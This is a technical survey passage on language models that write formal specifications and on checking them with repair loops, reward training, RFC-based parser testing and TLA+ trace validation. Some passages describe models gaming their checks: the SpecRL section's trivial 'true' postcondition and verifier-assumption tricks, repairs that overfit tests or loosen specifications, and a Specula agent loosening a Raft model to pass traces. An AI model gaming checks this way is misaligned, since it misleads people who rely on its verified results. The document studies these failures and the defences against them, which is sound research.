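Telling a model only that its draft failed is the least informative feedback, and amounts to asking it to try again. Faria and colleagues, who compared 110 generated contracts with an expert's, also measured roughly how much retrying helps. They ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, both from late 2025, in parallel on Dafny programs and counted a program as solved if the verifier accepted it along with the assertions in its tests. Together, the models solved 50.9% of the programs at the first attempt and 57.3% within five independent attempts. When they could revise their work using the verifier's error messages, they solved 98.2%. Much of that gain concerns proofs rather than the meaning of the specifications, since more than half of the programs also needed hints to help the verifier complete its proofs.

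A counterexample shows what went wrong but not why. Suppose the task is to find the most frequent number in a list, with a rule for ties, and the draft accepts 2 for the list [1, 2], where the right answer is 1. The model could let the smaller number win or the earlier one, and this case fits both. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Intent-aligned Formal Specification Synthesis via Traceable Refinement*, use a task like this to explain their system, VeriSpecGen, which also tells the model which requirement the failed test belongs to. It works as follows:

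1. A model splits the task description into requirements that each state one testable property. Here they are that the list isn't empty, that the result has the highest frequency, and that ties go a certain way.
2. For each requirement, the model writes inputs, a program supplies the outputs, and the model alters some outputs so that they violate the requirement. The system records which requirements each test belongs to. Call this map π.
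3. The model writes a draft in Lean, with a separate clause for each requirement where possible.
4. Lean tries to prove or disprove that the draft handles each test correctly. If it can do neither, a language model decides.
5. If F is the set of failed tests, the system collects the requirements they belong to, which is the union of π(t) over all t in F. It sends these to the model with some of the failed tests and asks for a repair of the affected clauses only.
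6. Once everything passes, the model writes new tests meant to break this particular draft. Any that succeed join the collection, and the loop continues.

Ye and colleagues compared several versions of the loop on VERINA, the benchmark in which Feng and colleagues found faulty reference specifications. Each version with a loop could run for up to 25 rounds, and those that used tests could write up to 60 tests per task. The table shows the percentage of tasks each version solved.

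| Feedback | Claude Opus 4.5 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|
| None (a single draft) | 59.0 | 29.3 |
| The model's own judgement | 72.2 | 27.0 |
| Test results | 73.8 | 20.9 |
| Test results traced to requirements | 81.0 | 48.9 |
| The same, plus tests meant to break the draft | 86.6 | 50.3 |

For Opus, test results were barely better than its own judgement until the system traced them to requirements. Qwen, a much smaller model, did worse with untraced test results than with no repair loop. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tracing, because the untraced version also skipped splitting the task into requirements, which Ye and colleagues consider the most important part. The full system also raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 50.7% to 72.0%. A Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose only from 15.8% to 23.0%, because a model has to be reasonably capable to use such detailed feedback.

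A language model also wrote the program that supplied the outputs in these runs. If the program gave a wrong output for a case, the loop pushed a correct draft towards that error. The gains came despite this risk, but a trusted reference would be a safer source of outputs.

Vaccarino and colleagues instead give the model a diagnosis, made without tests or a reference. Their tool, DRAGO, applies fixed rules to the draft and to the solver's behaviour. In a logic problem, it checks whether the premises contradict each other. If a set of constraints has no solution, it removes blocks of them to find which ones conflict. In a planning problem, it checks whether the goal could be reached if no action ever undid anything, and whether the draft declares as many objects as the text mentions. Each finding includes the kind of error, the part of the draft affected, the evidence and a suggested repair.

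DRAGO keeps a revision only if it runs, has fewer serious findings than the old draft and passes some further checks, for instance that it hasn't dropped a constraint to get a better-looking solution. Each accepted revision removes at least one serious finding, so a draft that starts with w of them goes through at most w accepted revisions, and the loop can't return to an earlier draft.

In the main baseline, the same model reviewed its own draft and then rewrote it. DRAGO and this baseline each ran for one round, using Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Qwen3-Coder 30B and Gemma 4 31B. Averaged over five benchmarks, DRAGO scored 12.9 percentage points higher than a single draft and 8.7 points higher than self-review. The two methods differed more in how often they broke correct drafts. Self-review broke 1,006 of 8,559 (11.8%), which was more than it fixed, while DRAGO broke 110 of 8,528 (1.3%).

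The rules also raise many false alarms. On the logic problems, with the two Claude models, they flagged 95.3% of the wrong drafts but also 42.6% of the correct ones (self-review flagged 100% and 90.6%). The acceptance check protects correct drafts by rejecting harmful revisions, and it caught 94.6% of those that would have broken one. Without it, accuracy fell by 5.1 points in logic, 1.8 in constraint solving and 0.9 in planning. But adding the check to self-review gained only 1.1 points on average, because the check only rejects bad repairs and doesn't produce better ones.

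Repairing only the drafts with syntax or runtime errors left the scores in logic and planning unchanged, since nearly all the wrong drafts there ran without errors. In constraint solving, where many drafts failed to run, it raised the score by 10.7 points. DRAGO can also miss wrong drafts, because a draft that leaves out a requirement usually runs without errors and contains nothing its rules can detect. The scores may not reflect some of these omissions, because in logic and constraint solving a draft only had to lead to the right answer. A loop with a reference can test for missing requirements by checking whether the draft accepts wrong outputs, so it makes sense to use the two methods together.

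### The same tests as a training reward

A repair loop improves one draft and leaves the model as it was. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SpecRL*, use tests to train the model to write better drafts in the first place. The model sees a Dafny program without its annotations, writes eight candidates and gets a reward for each. Training then makes candidates with above-average rewards more likely. The reward is

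r = 0.05 (contains code) + 0.15 (compiles) + 0.30 (verifies) + 0.50 × (share of wrong outputs rejected)

and a candidate that fails one stage gets nothing for the later ones.

A language model proposes about five inputs, including some near or beyond the limits of the precondition. The program runs on them, and the language model then changes each output into about three wrong ones that a loosely written specification might accept. The programs are deterministic, so any changed output is one the program can't produce for that input. If the existing specification rejects all the wrong outputs, a further step looks for weaknesses that the tests missed. The whole collection of 58,256 tests cost about $250.

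In one example, the program returns the largest number in a list, or −1 for an empty list. The tests include four wrong outputs: 14 (the sum), 100 and 3 for [3, 1, 4, 1, 5], and 99 for the empty list. A draft that covers only non-empty lists and requires the result to be at least as large as every element rejects only the 3, so it scores 0.50 + 0.50 × 1/4 = 0.625. If the draft also requires the result to be in the list, it rejects 14 and 100 too and scores 0.875. It must also cover the empty list to score 1.0.

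A model could exploit this reward by writing the postcondition "true", which always verifies. That postcondition would score 0.50 without rejecting anything, while a serious attempt that compiles but doesn't verify scores 0.20. Huang and colleagues therefore give zero to such empty specifications, and to candidates that alter the program or make the verifier assume what it should prove.

They trained four Qwen2.5 models, an older family, and tested them on 232 programs from a different source. With eight attempts per program, the largest model, with 7 billion parameters, improved from 11.2% to 16.8% of programs verified and from 21.4% to 27.0% of wrong outputs rejected. The paper's abstract reports these as relative gains of 50% and 26%. GPT-5.1, without this training, verified 22.8% and rejected 26.3%. These results are all poor, but a very small model roughly matched a large one at rejecting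 wrong outputs.

When Huang and colleagues replaced the partial credit with an all-or-nothing reward for specifications that provably imply the dataset's reference specification, the 7-billion-parameter model rejected only 20.0% of wrong outputs. In one program, which searches a list for an item by name, the reference specification required a match whenever the answer was "found", but didn't require the answer to be "found" whenever there was a match. It rejected two of eight wrong outputs. Training with the all-or-nothing reward produced a specification that also covered a match in first place. This specification was already stronger than the reference, so strengthening it further would have earned no more reward. It rejected five of the eight wrong outputs, while SpecRL's specification rejected all eight.

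Repair histories can also be used as training data. Ye and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-Coder 30B on 6,842 finished specifications, which raised its score on VERINA only from 29.4% to 30.4%. Training on the steps that led to those specifications, such as splitting the task and repairing clauses, raised the score to 47.6%. But this second training set had 121,531 examples, so the amount of data may explain part of the difference.

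### Repairs that only fit the tests

A model can make a failed test pass without correcting the mistake behind it. For example, a specification might describe a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except for those divisible by 100 but not by 400. The known tests are 2023, 2024 and 1900. Under the first draft, the answer is "yes" exactly when the year is divisible by 4, so the draft fails on 1900. The table shows three possible repairs and their results on two years the model hasn't seen.

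| Draft: "yes" exactly when the year is | 2023, 2024 | 1900 | 2000 | 2200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divisible by 4 | Right | Wrong | Right | Wrong |
| divisible by 4 and not 1900 | Right | Right | Right | Wrong |
| divisible by 4 and not by 100 | Right | Right | Wrong | Right |
| divisible by 4, and not by 100 unless also by 400 | Right | Right | Right | Right |

The three repairs give the same results on the known tests. "Not 1900" is clearly overfitted, and if somebody adds a test for 2100, the model can add that year as another exception. "Not by 100" is a sensible guess at the rule, but it gets 2000 wrong, which the first draft had right.

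Held-out tests, which the model never sees during repair, expose both mistakes. Ye and colleagues' scores come from VERINA's own tests, which the repair loop did not use. Lee and Heo gave their loop only three correct examples per task, and they warn that a draft can agree with all three and still fail on others. Once the model is shown a failure on a held-out test, that test is no longer held out, and the final check needs new ones.

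Fresh tests after each repair help for the same reason, but random ones may not be enough. The draft with the exception for 1900 is wrong for about 3 years in every 400. The chance that 100 random years miss all of them is (1 − 3/400)^100, or about 47%. A tester who tries years divisible by 100 would find the error almost at once. VeriSpecGen's last step looks for this kind of case. It added 5.6 points for Opus but only 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder 30B, which was presumably worse at inventing such cases.

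Both kinds of error also need rechecking after every change. For example, the model might repair the leap-year draft by allowing either answer for 1900. The failed test would then pass, but the draft would be too loose, and only a test with the wrong answer for 1900 would reveal this.

Loops that rely on a verifier alone run this risk, because weakening a specification is often the easiest way to get it verified. In Ayon and Ahmed's experiments with 120 Java programs, repair from verifier errors raised the number of programs that Llama 3 (8B) got verified from 57 to 103, but the share of mutants its specifications caught fell from 42% to 30%. For Phi 4, the number verified rose from 57 to 85 and the share fell from 73% to 63%. The share fell less for Gemma 3. These shares cover only the programs that were verified, so they may have fallen because the programs added by repair were harder.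 With GPT-4o, giving the failed draft to a fresh copy of the model raised the number verified from 79 to 94 without lowering the share of mutants caught.

SpecSyn uses two nested loops to keep repairs from loosening the specification. The inner loop repairs clauses until the verifier accepts them, and the outer loop looks for mutants that the specification fails to reject. The verifier then checks each new clause in case it is too strict. With GPT-5, from August 2025, 96.7% of the clauses were correct, and they covered 75.9% of an expert's clauses. Without the refinement steps, these figures fell to 85.3% and 63.3%. OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running on the same model with access to the verifier, reached 87.9% and 68.1%.

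SpecRL shows the opposite failure. When Huang and colleagues removed the reward for verification from the training of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, its specifications rejected more wrong outputs, 29.4% instead of 22.2%, but fewer of them verified than before any reward training. All the tests in SpecRL are wrong outputs, so without that reward nothing penalised a specification for being too strict.

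### How many rounds

Limits on repair attempts vary widely. DRAGO's experiments used one round, Expecto allows three repairs per piece, SpecSyn allows five rounds in each of its two loops, and VeriSpecGen allows 25. The time and computation add up quickly. SpecSyn needs about two hours, 148 model queries and 350 verifier calls per file.

Faria and colleagues' results give the clearest evidence that a moderate number of rounds is enough for strong models on short programs. They allowed nine repairs, and their pair of models solved 98.2% of the 110 programs within eight. Only two programs remained unsolved, so more rounds could have helped very little. The solutions also got longer as the models added patches, and the team had to write a separate procedure to remove whatever the proof didn't need.

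On harder problems, loops often run out of rounds before finishing a specification. Ye and colleagues ran VeriSpecGen with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 11,981 contest problems to collect training data. With a limit of ten rounds, it finished a specification for 6,842 (57%). Extra rounds can also lower scores if the feedback is poor. Qwen3-Coder 30B lost 8.4 points when it had up to 25 rounds of test results with no indication of which requirement each failure concerned.

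## Deciding whether the draft or the reference is wrong

A repair loop treats every counterexample as a mistake in the draft. But a working implementation only shows what somebody built, which may differ from what anyone intended. When the draft and the reference disagree, there are four possible verdicts:

- The draft is wrong, and the model should repair it.
- The reference has a bug, or it enforces different rules from those the draft is meant to describe. The draft should stay as it is.
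- The source text, such as a published standard, is ambiguous or silent on the case, so both behaviours are compatible with it.
- The test harness, which is the code that feeds cases to both sides and compares the results, is at fault. For example, it may have given the two sides different inputs.

*InSPECtor* (2026), a study of errors in machine-readable descriptions of processors, found that one bug often caused several mismatches and that a single mismatch had up to three separate bugs behind it. It therefore makes sense to run the same case again after fixing an error.

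Network protocols are a good place to study these verdicts, because they have both written standards and many working implementations.

### When the reference is more lenient than the standard

In *3DGen*, Fakhoury, Kuppe and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 draft specifications of 20 packet formats from RFCs, the documents that define internet standards. A packet is a short message sent over a network, and its format defines its fields and the values they may take. The drafts were in 3D, a small language that a tool called EverParse compiles into a parser, the code that reads incoming packets. EverParse guarantees that the parser accepts exactly the packets the specification allows. Lahiri, a member of the team, points out that the specification here is effectively the program, so any mistake in the draft ends up in the parser.

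The procedure had four steps:

1. One GPT-4 agent explains the format described in the RFC, a second writes it in 3D, and a third runs the tools and reports errors.
2. A solver works through the branches of a first draft and generates up to 200 packets that the draft accepts or rejects. The team adds a few real packets captured from networks.
3. Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, labels each packet as valid or malformed.
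4. If a draft disagrees with a label, the agents revise it, with a limit of 15 revisions per attempt.

Each format got five attempts, and only 9 of the 20 formats had an attempt that matched all of Wireshark's labels. Fakhoury and colleagues examined the other 11 and concluded that the drafts followed the RFC and that Wireshark didn't fully enforce it. For example, the RFC for TFTP, a file transfer protocol, lists five operation codes, but Wireshark accepts others too. Two of the researchers then compared the labels with the RFCs and corrected those they considered too lenient. With the corrected labels and some further runs of the loop, all 20 formats had at least one passing draft.

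Some of these rulings are more convincing than others. The RFC for GRE, a protocol for carrying one kind of packet inside another, requires a version number of zero, but Wireshark accepts other values. It uses the same code for a variant of GRE whose version number is 1, so accepting that value isn't necessarily wrong. The RFC for RTP, which carries audio and video, defines version 2 but doesn't clearly require a parser to reject other versions. The drafts rejected them anyway, and the team changed the labels to match.

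The paper also lists a requirement that the window field in TCP must not be zero. That looks like a mistake, since a TCP receiver sends a window of zero to make the other side pause. For IPv6, the paper describes the opposite problem. Wireshark rejected packets that the drafts accepted, because it also checks the data inside the packet, which the RFC's format doesn't cover. The score of 20 out of 20 therefore depends partly on debatable rulings, which the authors made after seeing where the drafts failed.

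The harness could also have caused false mismatches. Wireshark normally examines complete network traffic, so the team had to put a dummy outer header around TFTP packets, add dummy contents to six other formats and turn off checksums. Otherwise Wireshark would have reported errors unrelated to the drafts.

EverParse already had handwritten specifications for seven of the formats. For each one, the solver searched for a packet on which the handwritten specification and a draft disagreed. It proved that no such packet exists for IPv6 or Ethernet. For three formats, the handwritten specification was wrong. The UDP specification lacked a constraint on the length field, and the ICMP and VXLAN specifications each had a field that was too short. EverParse has since adopted the corrections.

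The drafts for the other two formats, TCP and IPv4, agreed with Wireshark on every test but were too loose. The IPv4 draft, for instance, lacked constraints on the header length and total length. The solver had generated the tests from an earlier draft, and working through a draft's branches doesn't specifically test constraints that the draft lacks. When the team generated tests from the handwritten IPv4 specification instead, the loop produced two drafts equivalent to that specification.

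GPT-4 is long out of date, and newer models would probably need fewer attempts, but they might also be better at satisfying a lenient reference. GPT-4's drafts for RTP kept the version rule through an average of 12 rounds of failed tests. If a model had dropped the rule, its draft would have passed, and nobody would have had a reason to check Wireshark's labels.

A successor called AutoParse was still in progress in 2025. *From Legacy to Verified Parsers with AI*, a set of slides by Ramananandro, describes how it separates the parsing code from the rest of an existing program, drafts a specification, and tests the draft against the old code. This helps replace a parser without disrupting the software around it, but it also treats the old parser's bugs as correct behaviour. Ramananandro, who also worked on 3DGen, warns that an imperfect system or document can't supply the ground truth, so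 users still have to review the specification.

What counts as a bug also depends on what the parser is for. An old principle of internet engineering advises programmers to be strict about what they send and lenient about what they accept. Ramananandro argues in *EverParse* that parsers should instead be "paranoid" about what they receive, because attackers can exploit lenient ones. Wireshark, a diagnostic tool, is lenient by design.

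If the model is shown the existing code, it may also copy the code's errors into the specification. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement along with a faulty program. The resulting specification occasionally passed verification on the faulty program, more often because the model had copied the program's error than because the specification was too weak. Testing the draft against that program can't reveal a copied error, since the two agree. Drafting from the written requirement alone avoids this.

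### Using a fallible draft to test implementations

Zheng, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Network Protocol Parsers with Traceable RFC Document Interpretation*, reversed the arrangement. Their tool, ParCleanse, uses GPT-4o to draft a packet format from an RFC, then uses the draft to look for bugs in existing parsers. Since the draft may be wrong too, the tool traces each mismatch to the passage that should settle it:

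1. The tool splits the RFC into sections. The model drafts a format for each and merges them, and the tool records which section each constraint came from.
2. For each variant of the format, a solver generates one valid packet, then changes it to break one constraint at a time.
3. The parser runs on all of these packets. If it accepts a packet that breaks a constraint, or rejects a valid one, the tool looks up the section behind that part of the draft.
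4. The model reads the section and decides whether the draft or the parser is right, citing evidence from the text. If it blames the draft, it also corrects it.

The tracing works because each packet breaks only one constraint. If a packet broke five and the parser accepted it, the tool couldn't identify which passage to consult.

One section of the RFC for Babel, a protocol that routers use to find paths through a network, illustrates two different verdicts. It forbids a router ID consisting entirely of zeros or entirely of ones. ParCleanse tried an ID of 0, and the parser in a widely used package, FRRouting, accepted it. The parser was wrong, and its developers fixed it. The same section has a reserved field that senders must set to 0 and receivers must ignore. The draft printed in the paper requires this field to be 0, so it would reject a packet with a 1 there, which a correct parser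 accepts. In that case, the draft is wrong. (The constraint would be right in a specification for senders.)

Across nine protocols, ParCleanse found 90 mismatches, including four crashes. It attributed 79 to the parser and 11 to the draft, and the authors agreed with 87 of these verdicts after manual review. The correctly identified parser errors came from 69 distinct bugs, 36 of which developers had confirmed. All but three of the confirmed bugs were in FRRouting. The Go networking library accounted for 26 of the 69, and its developers hadn't confirmed any of them, so the evidence for those is the authors' reading of the RFCs.

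The verdicts also improved the drafts. Before any corrections, the drafts contained 68% of the single-field constraints in the authors' handwritten specifications, and afterwards they contained 82%. The share of drafted single-field constraints that were correct rose from 88% to 98%. Constraints that link several fields, such as a length field and the data it measures, were harder, and the corrected drafts contained only 44% of them. ParCleanse can't test a parser for a constraint that is missing from the draft, so it would miss any bugs in how the parser handles that constraint.

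Comparing parsers with each other wouldn't have found the router ID bug, because another Babel implementation had the same one. On three protocols, Zheng and colleagues found 33 bugs with ParCleanse and 4 with ParDiff, a tool that looks for differences between implementations. ParDiff missed some bugs because the implementations shared them, and others because it stops exploring a path at the first mismatch.

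### How far to trust a model's verdict

ParCleanse's verdicts were 97% accurate, but a high score was easier to get because most of the mismatches were parser errors. All three wrong verdicts blamed the parser. If the draft was at fault in those cases, the model recognised 11 of 14 draft errors, or 79%, and a judge that always blamed the parser would have been right in 76 of 90 cases, or 84%.

Zheng and colleagues also gave the model the entire RFC instead of the relevant section. Accuracy fell to 84%, the same as attributing every mismatch to the parser, and the model didn't identify any draft errors. With a mature reference and a rough first draft, most mismatches would probably be draft errors, so a judge with this bias would do very badly.

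The model may also misread a passage the same way twice, because it both writes the draft and judges it. The prompt lets it blame only the draft or the parser, even if the RFC is wrong or unclear. ParCleanse assumes that the RFC is correct and clear, and Zheng and colleagues report that they didn't encounter any errors in the RFCs. *RFCLLM* (2026) criticises research on network protocols more generally for often assuming that models understand the standards perfectly.

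*RFCAudit* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, does not use a drafted specification. It had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each section of an RFC directly with the relevant code, fetch more code when needed, and then criticise its own reasoning. The system found 47 bugs in six protocols, and 81.9% of its reports were correct. GitHub's Copilot, which lacked this structure and ran on three models from 2024 and early 2025, found 26 bugs on average, and 77.5% of its reports were false alarms. Nearly one in five of RFCAudit's reports was still wrong, so a person should check them before anyone changes the code. This need not take long, as *ParCleanse* estimates five minutes per mismatch, or about seven and a half hours for all 90.

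### When the source text leaves the answer open

Dang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs help find Ambiguities in Protocol Specifications?*, looked for cases that a standard doesn't settle, mainly in 5G mobile networks. They treat a protocol as a state machine. For a state s and a message m that can arrive in it, let Δ(s, m) be the set of next states the text allows. If the set has exactly one member, the text settles the case. If it is empty, the text has a gap and needs a new rule. If it has two or more members, the text has a fork, meaning that it permits incompatible behaviours, and it needs either a narrower rule or a statement that any of them is acceptable.

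For example, a 5G network can tell a base station to end some of a phone's data sessions. The standard has no rule for a request that lists a session that has already ended. OpenAirInterface, an open-source implementation, ignores the outdated entry and ends the other sessions. Another, srsRAN, rejects the request and disconnects the phone. If a draft describes the first behaviour and the reference is srsRAN, the test will fail even though neither the draft nor srsRAN violates the standard. Changing the draft to match srsRAN would turn one developer's choice into a requirement.

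Dang and colleagues' tool, SpecLens, searches for such cases as follows:

1. It collects the text on one procedure, including the passages it refers to.
2. A language model looks for unclear points in each transition: whether it applies, and what happens if it does. Where relevant, the model also considers the order of events and whether something must eventually happen.
3. The model classifies each finding as a gap or a fork, and lists two to four behaviours that the text permits.
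4. Ordinary code compares these behaviours and discards the finding if nobody could observe a difference between them.
5. The tool designs a test that would reveal which behaviour an implementation has.

With GPT-5.4 mini, SpecLens produced 197 findings. Two experts checked 157 of them against the standards, and both accepted 145. For the 40 not checked this way, a review of the code showed that the two implementations behave differently. The paper counts both groups in its headline figure of 185 supported findings, but the 40 are weaker evidence of ambiguity because two implementations can also differ when the standard is clear and one of them violates it. In tests of findings from three models, 60 cases produced different behaviour in the two implementations. Nobody knows how many ambiguities the tool missed, since there is no complete list to compare with.

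More capable models were less reliable without this procedure. Dang and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 entire standards and let them search in their own way. Of the models' 530 findings, only 244 (46%) were real ambiguities. In another 185, the models mistook freedom that the standard grants on purpose for an omission. In one of these, the model quoted the clause that leaves the decision to the network operator. Another 30 findings concerned matters that the standard leaves to a different document.

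SpecLens doesn't decide whether a fork is deliberate. The text may permit two behaviours because its writers wanted to leave the choice open or because they overlooked the problem, and a person has to judge which.

### A procedure for settling disagreements

These studies suggest an order for investigating a mismatch. Reproducing the mismatch and checking the harness on a case with a known answer are worth doing first, because the other steps are pointless if the harness is faulty.

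When the draft and the reference disagree, the source text normally settles the dispute if it clearly allows only one behaviour. Checking this means finding the passage that the disputed constraint came from, in the right version of the document, and reading the documents it refers to. In DNS, for example, one RFC requires a server to increase a serial number after an update but doesn't specify by how much, and a second RFC allows any positive amount. A draft that requires an increase of exactly 1 is therefore too strict, even if the reference always adds 1.

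A language model can do much of this reading. The prompt should include the specific passage, require the model to quote it, and allow the answers "the text doesn't settle this" and "the test is faulty". To measure the model's bias, one can also plant known errors in the draft and count how many it recognises.

**If the text is unclear, a second implementation can help.** If it behaves differently from the first, the text may leave the behavior open, or one of the implementations may be wrong. If they agree, that is weak evidence of how people usually read the standard, because implementations can share bugs. The Babel parsers agreed and were both wrong. For the same reason, agreement between implementations shouldn't override a clear passage in the standard.

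Where the standard permits several behaviours, the person responsible for the specification has to decide what it should require. That person may also decide to depart from the standard where it is clear, perhaps because other software relies on an old bug. The specification should then describe the behaviour being kept and state that it differs from the standard.

**Record the ruling.** Without a record, the next repair may undo the decision, or another reviewer may decide a similar case differently. An entry for the GRE case might look like this:

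```
Case:        GRE packet with version number 1
Draft:       rejects it
Reference:   Wireshark accepts it
Source text: RFC 2784, version "MUST contain the value zero"
Ruling:      draft is right; Wireshark also covers a variant
             that uses version 1
Scope:       parsers for RFC 2784 only
Decided by:  name and date
New test:    version 1 must be rejected
```

The scope matters because a parser that also has to handle the variant would need the opposite ruling. The new test prevents a later repair from loosening the draft to match Wireshark. If someone revises the standard, the quoted passage shows which rulings to reconsider.

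## Checking models of whole systems against records of their execution

A packet parser accepts or rejects a given packet the same way every time, so testers can check it one packet at a time. Concurrent systems, where several processes run at once, and distributed systems, where several machines exchange messages, are less predictable. Whether a process gets a lock depends on who holds it at that moment, and the effect of two messages can depend on which arrives first. A test of inputs and outputs alone can miss an error, because two processes might briefly hold the same lock and still return the right results. These systems therefore need a state model and execution traces to check it against.

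### What a TLA+ model contains

TLA+ is a specification language for concurrent and distributed systems, used at Amazon and Microsoft among others. A model in TLA+ has variables, which describe the current state, and actions, each of which defines when a step may happen and how it changes the variables. Invariants are conditions that must hold in every state the model can reach. Here is a simple lock:

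```
VARIABLES locked, inside

Init == locked = FALSE /\ inside = {}

Acquire(p) == /\ locked = FALSE
              /\ locked' = TRUE
              /\ inside' = inside \cup {p}

Release(p) == /\ p \in inside
              /\ locked' = FALSE
              /\ inside' = inside \ {p}

MutualExclusion == Cardinality(inside) <= 1
```

The symbol /\ means "and", and a prime marks a variable's value after the step. The variable "inside" is the set of processes that hold the lock, and the invariant allows at most one. With two processes, A and B, the model has three reachable states: neither process holds the lock, A holds it, or B does. TLC, the standard model checker for TLA+, explores the reachable states and reports the steps that lead to any violation of an invariant.

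### Replaying a trace

Trace validation checks whether a model allows what the real system did. Cirstea, Kuppe and colleagues (2024), in *Validating Traces of Distributed Programs Against TLA+ Specifications*, describe a version of it for programs whose source code is available:

1. **Instrument the code.** A programmer adds logging wherever the program completes a step that corresponds to an action in the model, such as taking a lock or sending a message.
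2. **Record a trace.** The program runs and logs each event with a timestamp and the variables it changed. A script merges the logs from different processes into one sequence.
3. **Map events to actions.** The code and the model may use different names, and they may store the same information differently.
4. **Replay.** TLC starts from the model's initial state and reads the trace line by line. At each line, it can take only an action that fits the recorded event.
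5. **Compare.** The state after each action must match the recorded values. If several states match, TLC follows all of them, and the trace passes if at least one path reaches the last line.

The log may leave some variables out, in which case TLC tries to fill them in. The trace passes if the model allows at least one behaviour consistent with what was logged. An incomplete log is consistent with more behaviours, which makes the search slower. In one example, TLC explored 91 states to replay a fully detailed trace of 90 lines, but over half a million when the trace contained only the names of the events. Missing variables also make the test weaker, because TLC may fill them in with values the real system never had and so accept a trace it should reject.

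Cirstea and colleagues found mismatches between the code and the model in every system they tried. Some were bugs in the code. In one program, a manager had to wait until every participant was ready before committing a transaction, but it counted "ready" messages without checking who had sent them. If a participant sent the message twice, the manager could commit too early. In another system, the model was too strict because it didn't allow a machine to send a message to itself. Other mismatches arose because the code did in one step what the model did in two, and these require adjusting the logging or the replay.

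The method also works for a specification written after the code. Microsoft's Confidential Consortium Framework (CCF) uses a variant of Raft, a protocol for keeping identical logs on several machines. Its engineers drafted a model from the source code and corrected it using traces from existing tests. According to *Smart Casual Verification of the Confidential Consortium Framework* (2024), they made 107 changes to the model after introducing trace validation. Adding trace validation to a second model, which describes the guarantees CCF gives its users, took about one engineer-week.

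### A draft that passes every trace

Suppose that a language model drafts the lock above but leaves out the first line of Acquire, which requires the lock to be free. The recorded trace is:

| Line | Event | locked | inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A acquires | TRUE | {A} |
| 2 | A releases | FALSE | {} |
| 3 | A acquires | TRUE | {A} |
| 4 | A releases | FALSE | {} |
| 5 | B acquires | TRUE | {B} |
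| 6 | B releases | FALSE | {} |

The draft allows all six steps and produces the recorded state after each one, so it passes. But it also lets B acquire the lock while A holds it. A working lock never allows this, so that step won't appear in any trace, however long. TLC finds the error immediately, because if A acquires the lock and then B does too, "inside" becomes {A, B}, which violates the invariant.

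The next table compares this draft with three other faulty ones. In the last, Release has no condition and always empties "inside".

| Fault in the draft | Replay | MutualExclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Acquire doesn't require a free lock | Passes | Violated |
| A and B must take turns | Fails at line 3 | Holds |
| Release changes nothing | Fails at line 2 | Holds |
| Either process can release the other's lock | Passes | Holds |

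Replay, like running a single function, catches drafts that are too strict but can miss drafts that are too loose. Checking invariants catches a loose draft only if somebody has written down the property it violates. The last draft passes both checks, because the invariant doesn't limit who may release the lock.

A stricter replay can catch some loose drafts. Dubray (2026), in *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, computes every state that a draft allows after a recorded action and requires the recorded state to be the only one. A deliberately loose draft, which could give the lock to any thread whenever one thread asked for it, passed all 28 recorded steps under ordinary replay but only 11 under strict replay. Strict replay would also catch the missing condition in Acquire if the log included failed attempts, because when B asks for a lock that A holds, the recorded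 state stays the same but the draft lets B acquire it.

Strict replay, like a uniqueness check on a function's output, can reject a correct specification because it allows more than one result. For example, if a free lock may go to any waiting process, a correct model allows several next states and therefore fails strict replay.

### How well models specify real systems

Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *SysMoBench*, built a benchmark from eleven real systems, ranging from a 213-line lock in the operating system Asterinas to more than 5,000 lines of code that machines use to elect a leader. A language model gets the source code and a list of the actions to include, and writes a TLA+ model. Scoring has four phases:

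1. Syntax: is the draft valid TLA+?
2. Runtime: what share of its actions can TLC execute without errors?
3. Conformance: what share of the actions in the instrumented code replay without errors?
4. Invariants: what share of the properties written by experts hold?

Each draft has its own variable names, so a language model translates between them and the names in the traces and invariants. Cheng and colleagues inspected the translations and found no errors.

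The benchmark tested Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, and kept the best of five attempts. All four models date from 2025 and have since been overtaken. On the Asterinas lock, Claude scored 100% for conformance and the others scored 80%. On the version of Raft in Etcd, a widely used database, only Claude produced valid syntax, and its conformance was 7.7%. Translating the code statement by statement raised this to 15.4%. Across the benchmark, drafts violated 8.3% of the safety properties, which forbid bad states, and 41.9% of the liveness properties, which require something to happen eventually.

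*Can LLMs Model Real-World Systems in TLA+?*, a May 2026 SIGOPS post by members of the same team, reports that leading models scored close to 100% for syntax but averaged about 46% for conformance and 41% for invariants. When the team asked Claude to specify Etcd's Raft code, it wrote something close to the specification in the original Raft paper, with little specific to Etcd. Such a draft can look right to a reader who knows the protocol, but replaying traces from Etcd shows where it differs from the code.

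### Checking in both directions

*Specula* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2026) automates the whole procedure with coding agents. An agent reads the code, documentation and bug reports, proposes invariants, and writes a model with enough detail to test them. While writing, it records which part of the code each action in the model came from. It uses these records to add logging, runs the system to collect traces, and writes the program that replays them.

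If a trace fails, the agent repairs the model or the logging. It may overfit the repair, and the easiest way to do that with traces is to loosen the model. For example, if an action lets a machine vote for any candidate, every recorded election passes. Specula therefore runs TLC on the repaired model to check that the invariants still hold.

An invariant check caught a bad repair in a model of Kudu, a storage system that uses Raft. In Raft, a leader sends log entries to the other machines. To make a trace pass, the agent changed the model so that a machine always overwrote the end of its log with the entries it received. The traces then passed, but a delayed message in the model could erase a committed entry, which violated the invariant that no two machines disagree about a committed entry. The correct repair was to overwrite entries only where they conflict with the new ones.

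When an invariant is violated, the fault may be in the model, the invariant or the code. Specula's agents try to reproduce the violation in the running system, using the steps TLC found. If they can't, they go back to the model. Cheng and colleagues argue that mistaking a real bug for an error in the model will also come to light, because the "corrected" model will reject a trace. But this works only if some trace contains the buggy behaviour, and a rare bug may not appear in any.

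Attempting to reproduce violations was essential because only 47.5% of those that reached this stage were real bugs, while 48.8% came from errors in the model or the invariants. The agents had to repair the model for all 48 systems they worked on, revise the invariants for 36 and correct the logging for 33.

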